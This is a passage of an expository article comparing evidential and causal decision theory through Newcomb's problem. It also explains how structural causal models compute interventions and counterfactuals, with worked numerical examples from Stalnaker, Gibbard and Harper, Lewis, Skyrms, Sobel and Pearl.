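# Counterfactuals in decision theory and in structural causal models

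## Newcomb's problem, expected utility and structural causal models

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Much of the subject depends on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen, or would have happened, if something were different, such as "if she had studied, she would have passed." Causal decision theory, one of the two main schools, ranks acts by what would happen if the agent did each of them. Statisticians and computer scientists, mostly working on other problems, have developed structural causal models, which use a set of equations to evaluate the same kind of statement. The two traditions share a vocabulary but may not mean the same thing by it. This can be tested in cases where an act is evidence of something it does not causally influence, and the best-known such case is Newcomb's problem.

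### Expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how good an agent considers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard advice is to choose an act with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He mistakenly treats the result as fixed, although studying makes him more likely to pass. Suppose that passing has a utility of 100 for him, that the effort of studying subtracts 10, and that his chance of passing is 0.9 if he studies and 0.4 if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, compared with 40 for not studying.

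The expected utilities depend on how one reads the "if" in "0.9 if he studies". Probability theory offers one reading, conditional probability: Pr(S | A) = Pr(S and A) / Pr(A), the share of A-cases that are also S-cases. This works well for the student, but conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The encyclopedia's example is a coin of unknown bias, where heads on the first toss is a reason to expect heads on the second, though the first toss has no effect on the second.

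### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the difference matters a great deal, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick asks readers to imagine a being that they are very confident can predict their choices. In the version with round numbers, an agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. Some time earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Its forecasts are right 99% of the time. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

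| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nearly everyone who one-boxes gets $1,000,000, and nearly everyone who two-boxes gets $1,000, which seems like an excellent reason to take one box. But the million is already either in the opaque box or not, and in both cases taking the clear box too adds $1,000. Two-boxing therefore *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it has the better outcome in each column of the table. The student with the exam also argued from dominance, but his argument was bad because his act could affect whether he passed or failed. In Newcomb's problem, the columns describe a forecast that has already been made.

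Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and spells out conditions that most statements of the problem leave implicit. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor fills the boxes, cares only about the money, and values it in proportion to its amount. The predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Finally, given either act, nothing else the agent knows should change its estimate of the probability that the prediction is correct.

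One can easily break that condition about the agent's knowledge by accident. Neal discusses a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle with a 99% record asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, and she learns nothing from the 99% figure about what she would find by taking that box alone. Although the story resembles Newcomb's problem, it is closer to a variant with two clear boxes.

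Some philosophers dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction. Neal replies that a moderately good predictor needs only the statistical differences between groups of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes medical cases with the same structure, where one condition causes both an attractive behaviour and an illness, but the behaviour does not cause the illness.

### The evidential and the causal rule

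Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being done. With U for the utility and A for the act, the quantity to maximise is E[U | A=a], the average utility over the cases in which the agent does a. For a predictor with accuracy q, and with utility equal to dollars, the two figures are:

- E[U | A=one-box] = q × $1,000,000
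- E[U | A=two-box] = $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000

At 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Neal calculates that one-boxing has the higher expected payoff for any accuracy q above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss. Nozick thought near-certainty was crucial to the puzzle and presumed that at 60% everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts that, and many later writers set the accuracy at 90%.

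Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act only by what it would bring about. The agent should therefore choose the act a that maximises E[U_a], where U_a is the utility it would get if it did a. Neither act affects the forecast, so the probability m that the million is in the box is the same in both calculations. The expected payoff is m × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 more for two-boxing, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes whatever the value of m.

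The usual objection to CDT is that its followers end up poor. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) note in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that EDT agents almost always leave as millionaires and CDT agents almost never do. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people. According to the Stanford entry, they can agree that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time, while holding that the act of one-boxing is irrational once the contents of the boxes are fixed. In the entry's words, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good".

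That is a respectable position, but so far E[U_a] is only shorthand for "the utility that the agent would get". We can fill in the numbers for Newcomb's problem by common sense, but we need a method for working them out in more complicated cases.

### The parts of a structural causal model

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. Wang, Richardson and Robins list three major frameworks for it in *Causal Inference* (2026): potential outcomes, structural equation models and directed acyclic graphs. Pearl presents the structural causal model (SCM) in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) as combining features of all three.

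An SCM has exogenous variables, which stand for background factors that the modeller leaves unexplained, and endogenous variables, which the model explains. Each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. A probability distribution over the exogenous variables expresses uncertainty about the background. A *context*, written u, is a complete setting of the exogenous variables; *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on updating causal models, defines it the same way. If no variable depends on itself through a chain of others, the model is *acyclic*, and the context then determines the value of every variable.

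The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill:

- Gas level := Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame := Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked := Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas connection, the igniter and the presence of meat are exogenous. The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the other three are 0 or 1. In the context where the knob is at 3 and the others are at 1, the gas level is 3, the flame is 3, and the meat is at 3 (well done).

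The sign := marks an assignment, with causes on the right and the effect on the left. Unlike an equation, an assignment cannot be rearranged. In Pearl's example, the severity of a symptom equals some multiple of the severity of a disease, plus other factors. If this were written with an ordinary equals sign, anyone could rearrange it to put the disease alone on the left, and a careless reader might then suppose that the symptom influences the disease.

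One can draw the model as a *causal graph*, with an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y. The graph shows which variables depend on which, but not how. Pearl points out that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. Drawing an arrow only allows for a possible influence, whereas omitting it means assuming there is no direct influence.

An *intervention*, do(a), replaces the equation for a variable with a constant and leaves the other equations and the context unchanged. Suppose somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, which sets the flame to low whatever the gas level. We represent this by replacing the equation for Flame with Flame := 1 and solving the equations again. The meat is now rare. The gas level is still 3, because its equation has not changed and Flame does not appear in it. In the graph, the arrows into Flame disappear and the arrow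 out of it stays.

The *potential outcome* Y_a(u) is the value that Y takes in context u when A is set to a. So a candidate definition of U_a in causal decision theory is the value that the equations give for U after we replace the equation for A with A := a.

### Conditioning and intervening

Someone who sees a low flame on the grill can infer that the knob is probably at low, but someone who sets the flame to low with kerosene and a match learns nothing about the knob. Conditioning on Flame = 1 and intervening with do(Flame = 1) therefore lead to different beliefs about everything upstream of Flame, even though the variable has the same value in both cases.

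The difference becomes exact when one writes both expected utilities as sums over contexts, as Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, does:

- E[U | A=a] = the sum over all contexts u of Pr(u | A=a) × U(u)
- E[U_a] = the sum over all contexts u of Pr(u) × U_a(u)

In a context u where the agent does a anyway, setting A to a changes nothing, so U_a(u) = U(u). Statisticians call this property *consistency*. Contexts where the agent does something else have probability zero given A=a and drop out of the first sum, so U_a(u) can be written in both formulas. EDT and CDT therefore average the same utilities and differ only in how they weight them. EDT weights each context by its probability given the act, while CDT uses its unconditional probability.

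When the act carries no information about the background factors behind the outcome, the weights make no difference to the average. Pearl derives E(Y | do(x)) = E(Y | X=x) for a simple chain in which Z influences X, X influences Y, and the background factors are independent of one another. The equality can fail when X and Y have a common cause.

The encyclopedia's entry on causal models gives the example of Cheryl, who enjoys bananas. A condition K makes her more likely both to eat one and to get a migraine, but bananas do not cause migraines. A banana adds 1 to her utility and a migraine subtracts 20. Her expected utility is about −12 conditional on eating a banana and about −2.4 conditional on abstaining, because eating one is evidence of K. If an intervention sets whether she eats the banana, her chance of a migraine is 26% either way, and her expected utility is −4.2 with the banana and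 −5.2 without it. Most people find it obvious that Cheryl should eat the banana, but far fewer find the answer obvious in Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure with a predictor in place of the migraine.

### The running Newcomb model

MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem as a causal graph in which the agent's *predisposition* to one-box or two-box influences both the decision and the prediction. They need the extra variable because neither of the other two causes the other, and yet the two nearly always match. It takes very little to turn such a graph into a full SCM. Call the result the running Newcomb model. It has two exogenous variables, which are independent of each other and both unknown to the agent:

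- R, the agent's disposition, is one-box or two-box with probability 1/2 each.
- E, the predictor's error, is 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0.

Three equations give the act A, the prediction P and the payoff U:

- A := R
- P := R if E = 0, and the opposite of R if E = 1
- U := $1,000,000 if P is one-box and $0 if it is not, plus $1,000 if A is two-box

There is no arrow from A to P. A context is a pair of values for R and E, so there are only four to list. Column U gives what the agent receives when it acts on its disposition, and the last two columns give the potential outcomes.

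| R | E | Probability | A | P | U | U if A is set to one-box | U if A is set to two-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | 0 | 0.495 | one-box | one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| one-box | 1 | 0.005 | one-box | two-box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| two-box | 0 | 0.495 | two-box | two-box | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| two-box | 1 | 0.005 | two-box | one-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

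To apply EDT to one-boxing, we keep the two rows in which A is one-box and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1. The expected value is then 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. The same calculation for two-boxing gives 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so EDT favors one-boxing by $979,000.

Applying CDT means replacing A := R with a constant. The equation for P still contains R, so the prediction in each row does not change, and all four rows keep their original probabilities. The expected payoff is (0.495 + 0.005) × $1,000,000 = $500,000 in the one-boxing column and $501,000 in the two-boxing column.

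Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every row, which is the dominance argument. The CDT ranking therefore does not depend on the probabilities, although the expected payoffs do. If nine agents in ten were disposed to one-box, the chance of a full box would be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, and the CDT figures would rise to $892,000 and $893,000. The EDT figures would stay at $990,000 and $11,000, because how common each disposition is makes no difference once we condition on the act.

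A one-boxer will probably object to the third row, in which the predictor has correctly read an agent as disposed to two-box, but the intervention makes the agent take one box and get nothing. Across all four rows, the prediction is correct only half the time for an agent whose act is set to one-box. The intervention therefore removes the 99% accuracy that is central to the story. MacDermott and colleagues state explicitly that estimating such quantities by experiment would require assigning acts at random from outside the system, in a way that the predictor could not have foreseen. Sjölander's own model has an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, so an intervention further upstream than the act can change the prediction too. The arithmetic does not settle whether an agent who deliberates should think of its choice as a break in the equation A := R.

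The arithmetic also doesn't show that causal decision theorists had this calculation in mind. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981) begins with a person who asks what would happen if he performed each act, and who weighs propositions of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen". The founding papers of CDT date from the 1970s and early 1980s, while Pearl places the basic elements of the SCM in the mid-1990s. To work out what would happen in an SCM, one updates beliefs about the context on any evidence, replaces the equation for the act, and recomputes. In the running Newcomb model, this procedure and the philosophers' informal reasoning both put two-boxing ahead by $1,000. But the agent in that model has no evidence about its own disposition, and nobody has yet asked how it could one-box in a context whose equations lead to two-boxing. This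 leaves open whether the "would" in CDT is the one that an SCM computes.

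## How causal decision theory uses counterfactuals

In Newcomb's problem, the indicative conditional "If I take only one box, I will be a millionaire" and the counterfactual "If I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than if I took both" can both seem true. Fusco (2024), in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis's remark that indicatives persuade one-boxers, while counterfactuals persuade two-boxers such as himself. Fusco lists a proposal, Stalnaker's Thesis, that the probability of the indicative "if I do a, then s will hold" is the conditional probability Pr(s | a), which EDT uses. The founders of CDT needed a formula for the counterfactual and wrote down several.

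### Stalnaker's letter to Lewis

Robert Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), which he wrote in May 1972, contains the oldest of these formulas. Let Pr stand for the agent's probabilities, D(o) for how desirable the agent finds outcome o, and a > o for the conditional "if I did a, o would result". Stalnaker suggested that the expected utility of an act a is:

- the sum over all outcomes o of Pr(a > o) × D(o)

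Causal decision theory uses Pr(a > o), the probability that outcome o would occur if the agent did a, whereas evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the conditional probability Pr(o | a). Before causal decision theory was developed, Stalnaker had published an account of when conditionals like a > o are true, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. On his account, a > o is true if o holds in the nearest possible world where the agent does a. A possible world is a complete way that things could be.

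Stalnaker made the change because an act can be evidence of a good state without helping to bring it about. He wrote that "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason to act, since the agent would be changing the evidence while knowingly leaving the facts alone. He had just come across Nozick's paper, and he saw that his formula favours two-boxing while keeping the principle of maximising expected utility. He also thought that someone who has taken both boxes should bet that the million is not there, and someone who has taken one box should bet that it is. In his view the two-boxer has nothing to regret, because a different choice would have changed the fair odds but not the contents of the box.

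The formula also covers cases where the link between act and outcome may be partly causal. Stalnaker imagines a man deciding whether to smoke, who gives equal credence to two explanations of why smokers get more cancer. One is that a genetic disposition leads to both smoking and cancer, and the other is that smoking causes cancer. The man cannot find out whether he has the disposition. Suppose that 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get cancer, and that he thinks himself as likely to smoke as not. If the genetic explanation is right, his risk is 11% whatever he does. If smoking causes cancer, his risk is 20% if he smokes and 2% if he does not. Averaged over the two explanations, his risk would be 15.5% if he smoked and 6.5% if he did not. The extra risk counted against smoking is therefore 18 percentage points under EDT and 9 under Stalnaker's formula.

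### Gibbard and Harper's formula

Gibbard and Harper developed Stalnaker's suggestion and published it in 1978. They write the counterfactual with a box and an arrow, a □→ o, and distinguish two quantities:

- V(a) = the sum over all outcomes o of Pr(o | a) × D(o)
- U(a) = the sum over all outcomes o of Pr(a □→ o) × D(o)

They call V the *value* of an act. It measures how welcome it would be to learn that the agent had done it. They call U the *utility* of the act, and it measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. EDT maximises V and CDT maximises U, so U(a) is their version of E[U_a].

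In the running Newcomb model, the counterfactuals "if I took one box, I would get $1,000,000" and "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" are each true exactly when the opaque box is full. Each therefore has probability 0.5, so U is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both, as in the SCM. But the figures match only because we assumed that the forecast would have been the same whatever the agent did, which the formula does not require.

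### Why the counterfactuals must not backtrack

On a backtracking reading of a counterfactual, the past or the background conditions would have been different if the act had been different. People often use such counterfactuals. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep. Had he got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, describes two people who disagree about a jump. One says that the other would die if he jumped, because there is no safety net. The other replies that somebody without a death wish would jump only if there were a net, and so would survive. Neither seems to be wrong, since the first holds fixed the missing net and the second holds fixed the wish to live.

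Newcomb's problem has the same ambiguity. Suppose someone facing a perfect predictor takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, observes that many of us can hear two incompatible claims as true. One is that if this person had taken only one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the box would have contained the million. The other is that the predictor would still have forecast two-boxing, and the person would have got nothing.

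The formula's recommendation depends on which reading of the counterfactuals it uses. Suppose that in the running Newcomb model we let the disposition R change with the act and hold the predictor's error E fixed. Had the agent taken one box, it would have been disposed to do so, and the predictor would have forecast this unless E = 1. U(one-box) is then 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the same reasoning gives U(two-box) = $11,000. These are the EDT figures, so Gibbard and Harper's formula would favour one-boxing if it used backtracking counterfactuals.

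A good reason to exclude backtracking counterfactuals is that an agent deliberates about what it can affect, which is the idea behind Stalnaker's remark about the ostrich. A backtracking counterfactual describes what would have had to happen earlier for the act to come about, and the agent has no control over that. Excluding these counterfactuals just so that the theory recommends two-boxing would be circular. Gallow uses the term "causal counterfactuals" only for those that hold fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice influences.

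*Two-boxing is irrational* expresses doubt that the English subjunctive works this way, but grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that their conditional does. The stipulation is legitimate, but once the box-arrow is a technical term, two-boxers can't rely on how natural it sounds to say "I would be poorer". They have to argue that the stipulated conditional is the one that should guide choice.

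### Dependency hypotheses

Lewis published his own version, also called *Causal Decision Theory*, in 1981. It divides up the agent's uncertainty by means of *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis K specifies in full how the things that the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. Exactly one such hypothesis is true in any possible world. The agent usually does not know which, and its choice has no influence on the matter. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, sets out the resulting formula, which in the present notation is:

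- U(a) = the sum over all dependency hypotheses K of Pr(K) × V(a & K)

Lewis's formula contains an evidential calculation, because V is the same kind of quantity that EDT maximises, an average over possible worlds weighted by their conditional probabilities. This causes no problem here. Doing a might be evidence about which K is true, but the formula weights each K by its unconditional probability, and within a single K, how outcomes depend on acts is already fixed.

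For an agent who cares only about money, the running Newcomb model has two dependency hypotheses. Under the first, taking one box would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,001,000. Under the second, taking one box would yield $0 and taking both would yield $1,000. Each hypothesis has probability 0.5, so the utilities are again $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both.

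Lewis's formula has a restriction that Gibbard and Harper's lacks. V(a & K) is a conditional expectation, so it is undefined unless the agent gives a & K positive probability. In the running model, even the least likely combinations, such as two-boxing with a full box, have probability 0.005, so V(a & K) is always defined. If the predictor never erred, two-boxing with a full box and one-boxing with an empty one would both have probability zero, and Lewis's formula would give neither act a utility. Gibbard and Harper's formula would still work, because Pr(two-box □→ $1,001,000) would still be 0.5. Lewis answered that a rational agent is never so certain of anything. "Absolute certainty is tantamount to firm resolve never to change your mind," he wrote, and he found that objectionable.

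Brian Skyrms, who published his version in 1980, wanted to avoid counterfactuals because he thought them too ambiguous to serve as a starting point. For him K is a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence at the time of choice, and C is a specification of things that the agent may influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives his formula, in which D(C & K & a) is the desirability of the combination:

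- U(a) = the sum over all K of Pr(K) × [the sum over all C of Pr(C | K & a) × D(C & K & a)]

In Newcomb's problem, Skyrms's K would be a plain fact about the contents of the opaque box, such as its being full, and C would be the amount the agent takes home. Lewis's K is a statement of what each act would lead to. Both versions of K give the same two utilities here.

### Coins that nobody tosses

Gibbard and Harper assume, at least to present their main ideas, that for each act there is some definite outcome that would result. Chance makes this assumption doubtful. Gallow considers a bet that costs $100 and pays back $1 if a coin lands heads, so the bettor loses either $99 or $100. Suppose the agent declines and nobody tosses the coin. If the toss would have been pure chance, perhaps it is neither true that the coin would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. If so, both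 counterfactuals have probability zero, and every term in the sum is zero. The bet then has a utility of 0, the same as declining it, so an agent who follows the formula may accept a certain loss of at least $99.

The formula needs a probability for "it would have landed heads" and another for "it would have landed tails". Gallow points out that the truth of "it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is not enough to provide them. On some accounts of vagueness, a statement of the form "X or Y" can be true although there is no fact about which of the two holds.

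Lewis thought the difficulty arises only for coins that are not tossed. In a 1982 letter to Rabinowicz, he considered a fair coin that somebody is about to toss and that will in fact land heads. He held that this coin *would* land heads if tossed, even though its chance of doing so is only 50%. A coin that nobody tosses has no actual result to make such a counterfactual true.

His remedy was to replace definite outcomes with chances. A dependency hypothesis becomes a list of counterfactuals, one for each act, of the form "if I did a, the chances of the various states would be such-and-such". Even if there is no fact about how the untossed coin would have landed, it can still be true that heads would have had a 50% chance. The bet is then worth 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50, so the agent should decline it.

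Skyrms's formula gives the same result, because the probability of heads given K and the bet is 0.5. Skyrms also defined the counterfactual so that the probability of "if I did a, o would result" is the agent's expectation of the chance of o given a. Fusco calls this Skyrms's Thesis. With this definition, Skyrms was willing to accept Gibbard and Harper's theory after all.

Howard Sobel put the chances directly into the formula. As Rabinowicz presents it:

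- U(a) = the sum over all worlds v of Pr(v) × [the sum over all worlds w of T_v,a(w) × D(w)]

Here v ranges over the worlds that might be the actual one, and w over the worlds that might come about if the agent did a. The *tendency* T_v,a(w) is the chance, as things stand in v, that w would come about if the agent did a. Assigning each v probabilities over the worlds where the agent does a, in this way, is a form of imaging. Sobel reads a counterfactual as true when the tendency is 1, and for intermediate cases he uses a graded conditional: if it were that a, it could be, to degree k, that o.

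Lewis argued that his formula and Sobel's are equivalent. This holds if the agent's probabilities, given the act and the facts about tendencies, always match those tendencies. They might not match for an agent that believes it has foreknowledge of a chance event. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin is fair, but has a hunch that makes it 80% confident of heads. It can take a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $150 on tails. The bet is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $150 = $50 if the outcomes are weighted by the agent's confidence, but −$25 if they are weighted by the chances.

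Rabinowicz at first took such cases to show that the two theories give conflicting advice. Lewis wrote back that he had deliberately set them aside, and gave an example. You can spend all your money on armour that greatly improves your chance of surviving a battle, but you also have trustworthy news from the future that you will survive. This news is evidence about the outcome itself, and it does not mention whether you bought the armour. Lewis said he had "no idea" whether buying it would be rational, and thought that people with firm two-boxing intuitions might be just as puzzled.

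Even the chances may not always be definite. Gallow quotes an example from James Joyce, another causal decision theorist. If you had one more child than you ever actually have, what would be the chance of her becoming a dentist? Joyce thinks the actual facts don't support any answer, so he preferred Sobel's approach. Lewis had his own misgivings about assuming definite chances, but kept the assumption.

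These differences rarely affect what an agent should do. Gallow proves that the main formulas agree whenever it is settled what each act would lead to, provided that each outcome's description includes the act itself and everything the agent cares about.

### Causation or counterfactuals

Nearly all of these formulas are about what would happen, although the theory is called "causal". Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that the name "causal decision theory" covers two theories. One is counterfactual decision theory, which evaluates an act by the outcomes that would be likely if the agent performed it. Hedden considers it better than the other, causal decision theory "properly so called". The objections to causal decision theory rest on three kinds of case in which what an act causes differs from what counterfactually depends on it.

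In one case, you want a window broken and don't care how. Somebody else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw one too, yours will knock the other aside and break the window instead. Your throw would then *cause* a good result, and doing nothing would not. But the window will break either way, so throwing would be a waste of effort. Hedden accepts that every existing version of CDT gives this answer, but objects that it conflicts with the theory's guiding idea that one should judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

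Gallow replies that there are two causal relations here and that CDT was only ever about the second. The first, *token causation*, relates particular events, as when a throw causes a breakage. It is relevant to blame, so if you throw, you should pay for the glass. The second, *causal influence*, relates questions, such as whether you throw and whether the window breaks. It is relevant to control, and you have no control over whether this window breaks, because whether you throw makes no difference to that. On Gallow's reading, CDT is based on the idea that an agent should disregard whatever it cannot influence, which is a good reason not to throw.

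The textual evidence mostly supports Gallow. Lewis's paper opens with the idea of doing what will "most tend to cause good results", which sounds like token causation, but Gallow calls such phrases slips and shows that Lewis and Skyrms write far more often of influence and control. Lewis defined causal dependence using counterfactuals about chances, and Joyce called decision making "an essentially subjunctive endeavor". Gallow suggests that Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce kept the word "causal" so that people with different analyses of causal influence could all accept the theory. Céspedes, in *Overdetermination in Intuitive Causal Decision Theory*, also concludes that the notion of causation in all versions of CDT is not the most intuitive one. Hedden's objection therefore succeeds against a popular slogan but does not affect the theory's formulas.

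Little practical advice depends on who is right. Gallow finds no substantive disagreement between Hedden and any of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel or Joyce. But the dispute does bear on whether an SCM could supply what CDT needs. If CDT were about token causation, potential outcomes would not be enough, because they record only what would happen under each act, not which event caused what. They are enough in the window example. Suppose that in the SCM the window breaks if either person throws, that a broken window is worth 10 to you, and that the effort of throwing lowers your utility by 1. If the context includes the other person's throw, the window breaks whether we set your act to throwing or to not throwing. Your utility is 9 if you throw and 10 if you don't, and we can calculate this without deciding which rock caused the damage.

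Causal decision theorists still disagree over which counterfactuals to use. According to Gallow, Lewis used English counterfactuals in their standard reading, while Skyrms used regimented ones that, by stipulation, hold fixed everything the choice does not influence. Gallow groups intervention-based versions of CDT with Skyrms's. If English counterfactuals sometimes backtrack, as they may when the agent believes that the distant past determines its choice, a theory that uses them and one that uses interventions could recommend different acts.

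## How a structural causal model computes counterfactuals

An SCM computes a counterfactual by holding the exogenous context fixed and changing only one equation, whereas a counterfactual stated in English leaves open what is held fixed.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Suppose an agent in the running Newcomb model has taken both boxes and found $1,000. How much would it have got by taking only the opaque box? Pearl answers such questions with a procedure that De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, sets out formally:

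- Abduction: update the probabilities of the contexts on the evidence e, from Pr(u) to Pr(u | e).
- Action: replace the equation for the variable in question with a constant.
- Prediction: solve the new set of equations in each context, and weight the results by Pr(u | e).

The agent took both boxes, so R is two-box by the equation A := R. It found only $1,000, so the opaque box was empty and the forecast P was also two-box. The forecast matches the disposition only when E = 0, so one of the four contexts remains, and its probability rises from 0.495 to 1. We then replace A := R with A := one-box. The forecast does not depend on A, so the box is still empty and the payoff is $0.

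Evidence often leaves more than one context possible. If we know only that the agent took both boxes, R is two-box, but there is still a 1% chance that the predictor made an error. If the agent had taken one box, it would have got $0 if there was no error and $1,000,000 if there was. The average is $10,000, compared with $500,000 when we had no evidence.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose we know only that the agent left with some money. This excludes the context in which a one-boxer finds an empty box, and the remaining contexts have a total probability of 0.995. One-boxing pays something in those with a total probability of 0.5, so the probability that the agent would have got something by one-boxing is 0.5 / 0.995, or about 50%. If we had set the act to one-box first and then conditioned on the agent's getting some money, the answer would have been 100%, because we would have applied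 a fact about the actual payoff to the hypothetical one.

Intervening before conditioning on the evidence is the wrong order, and sometimes it gives no answer. Özçep, in the lecture course *Non-Standard Databases and Data Mining*, describes a driver who took a slow road, arrived after an hour, and thinks the freeway would have been quicker. We cannot set the route to the freeway and then condition on a drive of one hour, because the length of the freeway drive is what we want to know. We need two symbols, one for the driving time on each road.

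The same course has an example with continuous variables, in which a pupil's exam score is 0.7 times the encouragement he receives, plus 0.4 times his homework, plus a background term. Joe has 0.5 units of encouragement, does 1 unit of homework and scores 1.5, so his background term must be 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. This term stands for everything else about Joe that affects his score, and we keep it fixed. With twice the homework, he would have scored 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9.

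An intervention that keeps the context fixed can still change other variables. De Lara imagines an employer whose evaluation of job candidates depends on their gender and work experience, where gender also affects experience. Suppose that being a man adds 2 points of experience, that each point of experience adds a point to the evaluation, and that being a man adds 1 more point directly. If we intervene on a woman's gender in this SCM, her experience changes too, and her evaluation rises by 3. A statistician who compares men and women with equal experience, and makes the usual assumptions for reading that comparison causally, will get 1. Both results may be written as a difference between potential outcomes, and De Lara warns against treating the two approaches as interchangeable without an argument.

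### Two worlds with one context

A twin network also shows the whole procedure in a single diagram. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) draws a model's variables twice, once for the actual world and once for the counterfactual world, and connects both copies to the same background variables.

For the Newcomb example, the first copy contains A, P and U with their original equations. The second contains A′, P′ and U′, where A′ is fixed at one-box and has no incoming arrow. R and E feed both copies. We enter the evidence in the first copy, which changes the probabilities of R and E, and therefore those of P′ and U′. To compare more acts, we add a copy for each.

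The same idea gives a formula for the joint probability of outcomes under different interventions, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use as a definition:

- Pr(Y_x = y and Z_w = z) = the sum of Pr(u) over all contexts u in which Y_x(u) = y and Z_w(u) = z

This is a cross-world quantity, meaning it depends on potential outcomes under two or more settings in the same context. If we computed each world separately, we would learn that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or $0 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000 or $1,000, each with equal probability. We would not learn which payoffs occur together. When both worlds share a context, the box is either full in both or empty in both, so two-boxing always pays $1,000 more.

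Suppose instead that each world had its own R and E, drawn independently. In a quarter of cases the box would be full for the one-boxer and empty for the two-boxer, and one-boxing would pay $999,000 more. The expected payoffs would be the same as before, but two-boxing would no longer dominate. The dominance argument therefore depends on a shared context, but the CDT calculation of expected payoffs does not.

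### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what we can infer about one variable from another, as in Pr(y | x). Intervention concerns what would happen if somebody set a variable, as in Pr(y | do(x)). The counterfactual level concerns what would have happened if the variable had been set differently, given what did happen, as in Pr(Y_x = y | x′, y′).

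Bareinboim and colleagues work through an example with an invented drug for which the three levels give different answers. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and the drug helps them but harms everyone else. Doctors usually give it to patients with high blood pressure, which in this model only resistant patients have.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many treated and untreated patients survive? | 74% and 32% |
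| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took the drug, or if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | How many untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug? | 2% |
| Counterfactual | How many untreated patients who survived would have died with the drug? | 89% |

A randomised trial would show that giving the drug to everybody is a bad idea, although someone who looked only at survival rates would recommend it. The counterfactual figures show that the doctors were right to withhold the drug from nearly all the patients who did not receive it.

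Answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes the move downwards as a projection that takes the joint distribution over all the worlds and keeps only the distribution within each. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that lower-level answers almost never determine all the higher-level ones. For an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution over SCMs, the probability that they do is zero.

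In some cases, experiments do determine the counterfactuals. One such case is when Y always takes whatever value an experimenter gives X, because Y must then do so in every context.

### Different counterfactuals, same experiments

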